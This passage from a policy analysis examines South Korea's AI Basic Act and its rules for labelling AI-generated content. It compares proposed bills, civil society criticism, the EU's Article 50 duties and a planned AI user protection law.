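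C2PA is an odd remedy for fragility, because its records can also be lost and making them voluntary does not make them more durable. The argument about harm is stronger, since a caption saying that AI made a sexual deepfake does little for the person it depicts. That is a reason to add rules against such harms, but labels can still help with the separate problem of people mistaking AI output for a real recording.

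### The government's reply and Ahn Cheol-soo's bill

Before the Act took effect, MSIT softened the draft Decree and promised the grace period. It has since agreed to reconsider the Act itself. In late March 2026 it set up a 50-member study group with three divisions, one for academics and specialists in the legal system, one for industry and one for civil society. *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reports that a working party began turning the group's ideas into draft articles in September. The working party also considers the bills already before parliament. On the most divisive points, it may write two or more versions of an article.

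Ahn Cheol-soo, of the opposition People Power Party, filed one of those bills in July. Ahn says it would require developers to apply machine-readable marks and service operators to apply labels that users can recognise. In September, a bill that divides the duty this way was still under committee review.

Ahn's bill would divide the labelling work between companies, as many of them want, but it might not reduce that work. An operator can now choose either kind of label for ordinary output. Under the bill, the same output would seem to need both, one from the model's developer and one from the service operator. The service operator could no longer rely on a watermark and a message at download, unless the message counted as a recognisable label. A company that runs an app on its own model would presumably have to provide both labels.

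### Civil society and the Human Rights Commission

Civil society groups have criticised the Act at least as strongly as companies have, but mostly over issues other than labelling. Their main demands concern people who are affected by AI without using it.

The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, published its opinion on the draft Decree on 21 December 2025. Eight days later the digital committee of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, joined consumer groups, unions and others in urging the government to accept it. Korean civil society organisations' *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* summarises the opinion in eight points:

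- The Decree should define the high-impact fields concretely, and include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- Companies responsible for high-impact AI should have duties to protect affected people, such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants.
- The exemption for defence and national security should be narrower.
- Safety duties should begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the draft's threshold.
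- Companies should keep documents on high-impact AI for ten years instead of five, and should have a firm duty to cooperate instead of a duty to try.
- Impact assessments should check a system's purpose, and companies should repeat them before major changes.
- The Decree should not create exceptions to government investigations that the Act does not authorise.
- Human rights experts should sit on the National AI Strategy Committee and help to write the guidelines.

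Some of the eight points would affect transparency, though none is about labelling AI output. A clearer definition of high-impact AI would settle who must give prior notice, and human rights experts might well have written different guidelines.

In a January interview, *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (김성이, 2026), Chang Yeo-kyeong, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, objects mainly that the Act frees hospitals, employers and others that use AI from responsibility. On this reading, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a user, so nobody has to tell the patient about it. Better watermarks would not help that patient. Chang wants affected people to have rights of their own, including a right to an explanation.

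The institute had already set out wider objections with Jinbonet, a digital rights network. In *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act for banning no AI systems, defining high-impact AI too narrowly, exempting defence, offering affected people weak remedies and setting insufficient penalties. The criticism of penalties also applies to labelling, and on this they disagree with the companies that wanted a grace period.

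The groups object to the process as well as the text. In Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview by a German political foundation, Chang complains that MSIT shut civil society out of the law-making and did not consult the Human Rights Commission. The study group's civil society division partly addresses the first complaint, although it was created after the Act took effect. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reports that the commission had asked parliament to be cautious about a bill to suspend some of the duties on companies.

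### What happens to labels on platforms

Most people see AI-made pictures and videos on social media or streaming services, which the Act does not require to keep the labels. *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (홍, 2026) reports that Park Ji-yeon, another BKL lawyer, raised this problem at a seminar on 16 November 2026. Park pointed out that one company has to apply the label while another controls whether it stays on, and argued that a separate law should make platforms responsible for preserving it.

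The Act also does not penalise individual users who remove labels. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told Digital Today that the law should address this and add a "distributor" category to cover platforms such as YouTube.

Supporters of stricter rules often cite sexual deepfakes. The police recorded 1,827 deepfake sex crimes between November 2024 and October 2025, about 50 per cent more than in the previous twelve months, and arrested 1,438 people. The problem is serious, but labels would do little to solve it. The acts are crimes whether or not the video carries a label, and someone willing to commit them is unlikely to follow a labelling rule. Durable labels would probably help more against fake news footage or advertisements, which do harm only if viewers believe them.

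### The bills from Cho In-cheol and Kim Dae-sik

Two lawmakers, Cho In-cheol of the ruling Democratic Party and Kim Dae-sik of the People Power Party, have proposed penalties for tampering with labels. The table compares their bills as Digital Today describes them, with approximate dollar amounts.

| | Cho's bill | Kim's bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Law to amend** | Information and Communications Network Act | AI Basic Act |
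| **Who has duties** | AI companies and platforms above a certain size | Operators |
| **What they must do** | Support watermarks and take technical measures against damage, forgery and alteration | Insert a code, text or symbol into the output itself that users can clearly identify |
| **Tampering** | Bans it when people distribute AI-made content | Makes it a crime |
| **Penalty** | Administrative fine of up to 10 million won ($7,000) | Criminal penalties, including a fine of up to 20 million won ($14,000) |

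Only Cho's bill would require platforms to protect labels. Kim's bill would instead deter tampering by making it an offence, apparently for ordinary users too. The offence would need to be limited to intentional tampering, because people can remove a file's metadata by accident.

Kim's bill would also change labelling at the source. Operators could apparently no longer leave a picture unmarked and put the label in the surrounding interface, and an invisible mark would hardly count as something users can clearly identify. Even the cartoon cat would need a visible label from the moment it appeared. This rule would be simple to enforce, but it goes in the opposite direction from Kim Woo-young's bill and most of what companies have asked for.

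Neither bill seems to have become law. When Park spoke in mid-November, platforms still had no clear duty to preserve labels.

### How the EU divides the duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes providers, which develop or supply an AI system, from deployers, which use it. The table compares the EU rules, as 김 describes them, with the Korean rules.

| Situation | EU | South Korea |
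|---|---|---|
| **Someone talks to a chatbot** | Provider designs it so that people can tell it is AI from the first interaction | Operator gives prior notice, for which the terms of service may be enough |
| **AI makes an ordinary picture** | Provider adds a machine-readable mark | Operator chooses a visible label, or a machine-readable mark plus a notice |
| **AI makes a deepfake** | Provider adds a machine-readable mark, and deployer adds a visible label | Operator adds a visible or audible label |
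| **A company publishes AI text on public affairs without real human review** | Deployer labels it | The tool's operator labels it, but a publisher that is only a user has no duty |
| **A company uses emotion recognition** | Deployer tells the people concerned | Article 31 has no specific rule; users receive prior notice if the system is high-impact |

Korea and the EU differ most in who must tell the public that content is AI-generated. Suppose a cosmetics company uses an outside image generator to create a photorealistic model for an advertisement. Korea treats the company as a user, so the generator's operator must label the file, but the company need not tell viewers. Kang told 김 that the EU's guidance requires a label when such an advertisement reaches its audience, and that the same applies to films. The film company in Shin & Kim's de-aging example, which has no duties in Korea, could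 therefore have to label its film in the EU.

The EU duties 김 describes apply to providers and deployers, but not to platforms that merely carry other people's content, so the EU approach does not fully close the distribution gap. Jung Won-jun, the researcher at Lee & Ko, wants Korea to cover platforms too. Under Jung's proposal, providers would supply machine-readable marks and the tools to detect them, service operators would inform people when they first see the content, and platforms would preserve existing marks. The rules would be strict for deepfakes, impersonation and subjects such as elections and public health, and lighter for spell-checking or in-house use.

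Jung also argues that light Korean rules could prove expensive. A company that builds its labelling system only for Korea may have to build another before it can sell in Europe, where a breach can bring a fine of 3 per cent of revenue. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, that would be a thousand times the Korean maximum. The argument is good for exporters, though weak for a start-up with only Korean customers. For smaller firms, Jung proposes shared marking tools, testing facilities and standard contracts. Companies that follow an approved standard would also be presumed to comply.

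### MSIT's reform proposal

MSIT plans to present its changes to the Act at a public hearing in December 2026. According to 홍, the study group met 49 times to prepare them, and the main change is to whom the law covers. That change could settle the dispute over developers and service operators, and might give hospitals, employers or platforms new duties. 홍 says the proposal covers the issues raised at the November seminar, but does not report what it would require of platforms. MSIT intends to address AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, through safety guidelines first because discussion of legislation is not far enough along.

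The proposal will have to fit a framework for AI legislation that the National AI Strategy Committee adopted on 6 November. Under it, the government should consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before writing a new one. 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, explains that the committee adopted it because lawmakers had filed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. The framework makes Park's idea of a separate law for platforms harder to pursue. Cho's bill fits better because it amends an existing law.

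### The planned AI user protection law

The media regulator (방송미디어통신위원회) wants a new law to protect users of AI services supplied over communications networks. One of its commissioners, Ryu Shin-hwan, announced the plans in September 2026, as the Electronic Times reported in *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진* (2026). The planned law would give users the right to refuse to use AI and to demand an explanation, among other rights.

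Kwon Eun-jeong, a law professor at Gachon University who leads the regulator's research group, presented an outline of an AI user protection law on 30 November. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (서, 2026) describes four categories of service: generative AI, conversational AI, AI companions and agents. The law would bar companies from exploiting users' vulnerabilities, obstructing cancellation or distorting AI results for their own or a third party's benefit. Companion services would face limits on designs that encourage emotional dependence. An agent would have to ask the user before taking important actions, and if the agent caused harm by acting without asking, the law would presume its operator was at fault.

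These proposals mostly concern how a service treats its users, while labels also have to inform people who see the output later. None of the proposals 서 describes would require a video platform to preserve the label on a deepfake someone else made. The law could still change how companies disclose AI in chatbots. The Korea Internet Self-governance Organization, an industry body, is preparing voluntary rules for character chatbots that include telling users they are dealing with AI.

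Companies fear answering to two regulators for the same service. Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at Wrtn Technologies, wants voluntary rules to come first and asks the government to consolidate regulation. Han Seung-hye, from an association of internet companies, warned that service providers could become responsible for technical features that only the model's developer can change. Kwon's outline would give the new law priority on user protection but adjust its duties where a company has already taken equivalent measures under the AI Basic Act or another law. It would also introduce revenue-linked fines for prohibited conduct and for defying corrective orders. These could cost a large company far more than the AI Basic Act's 30 million won fine.
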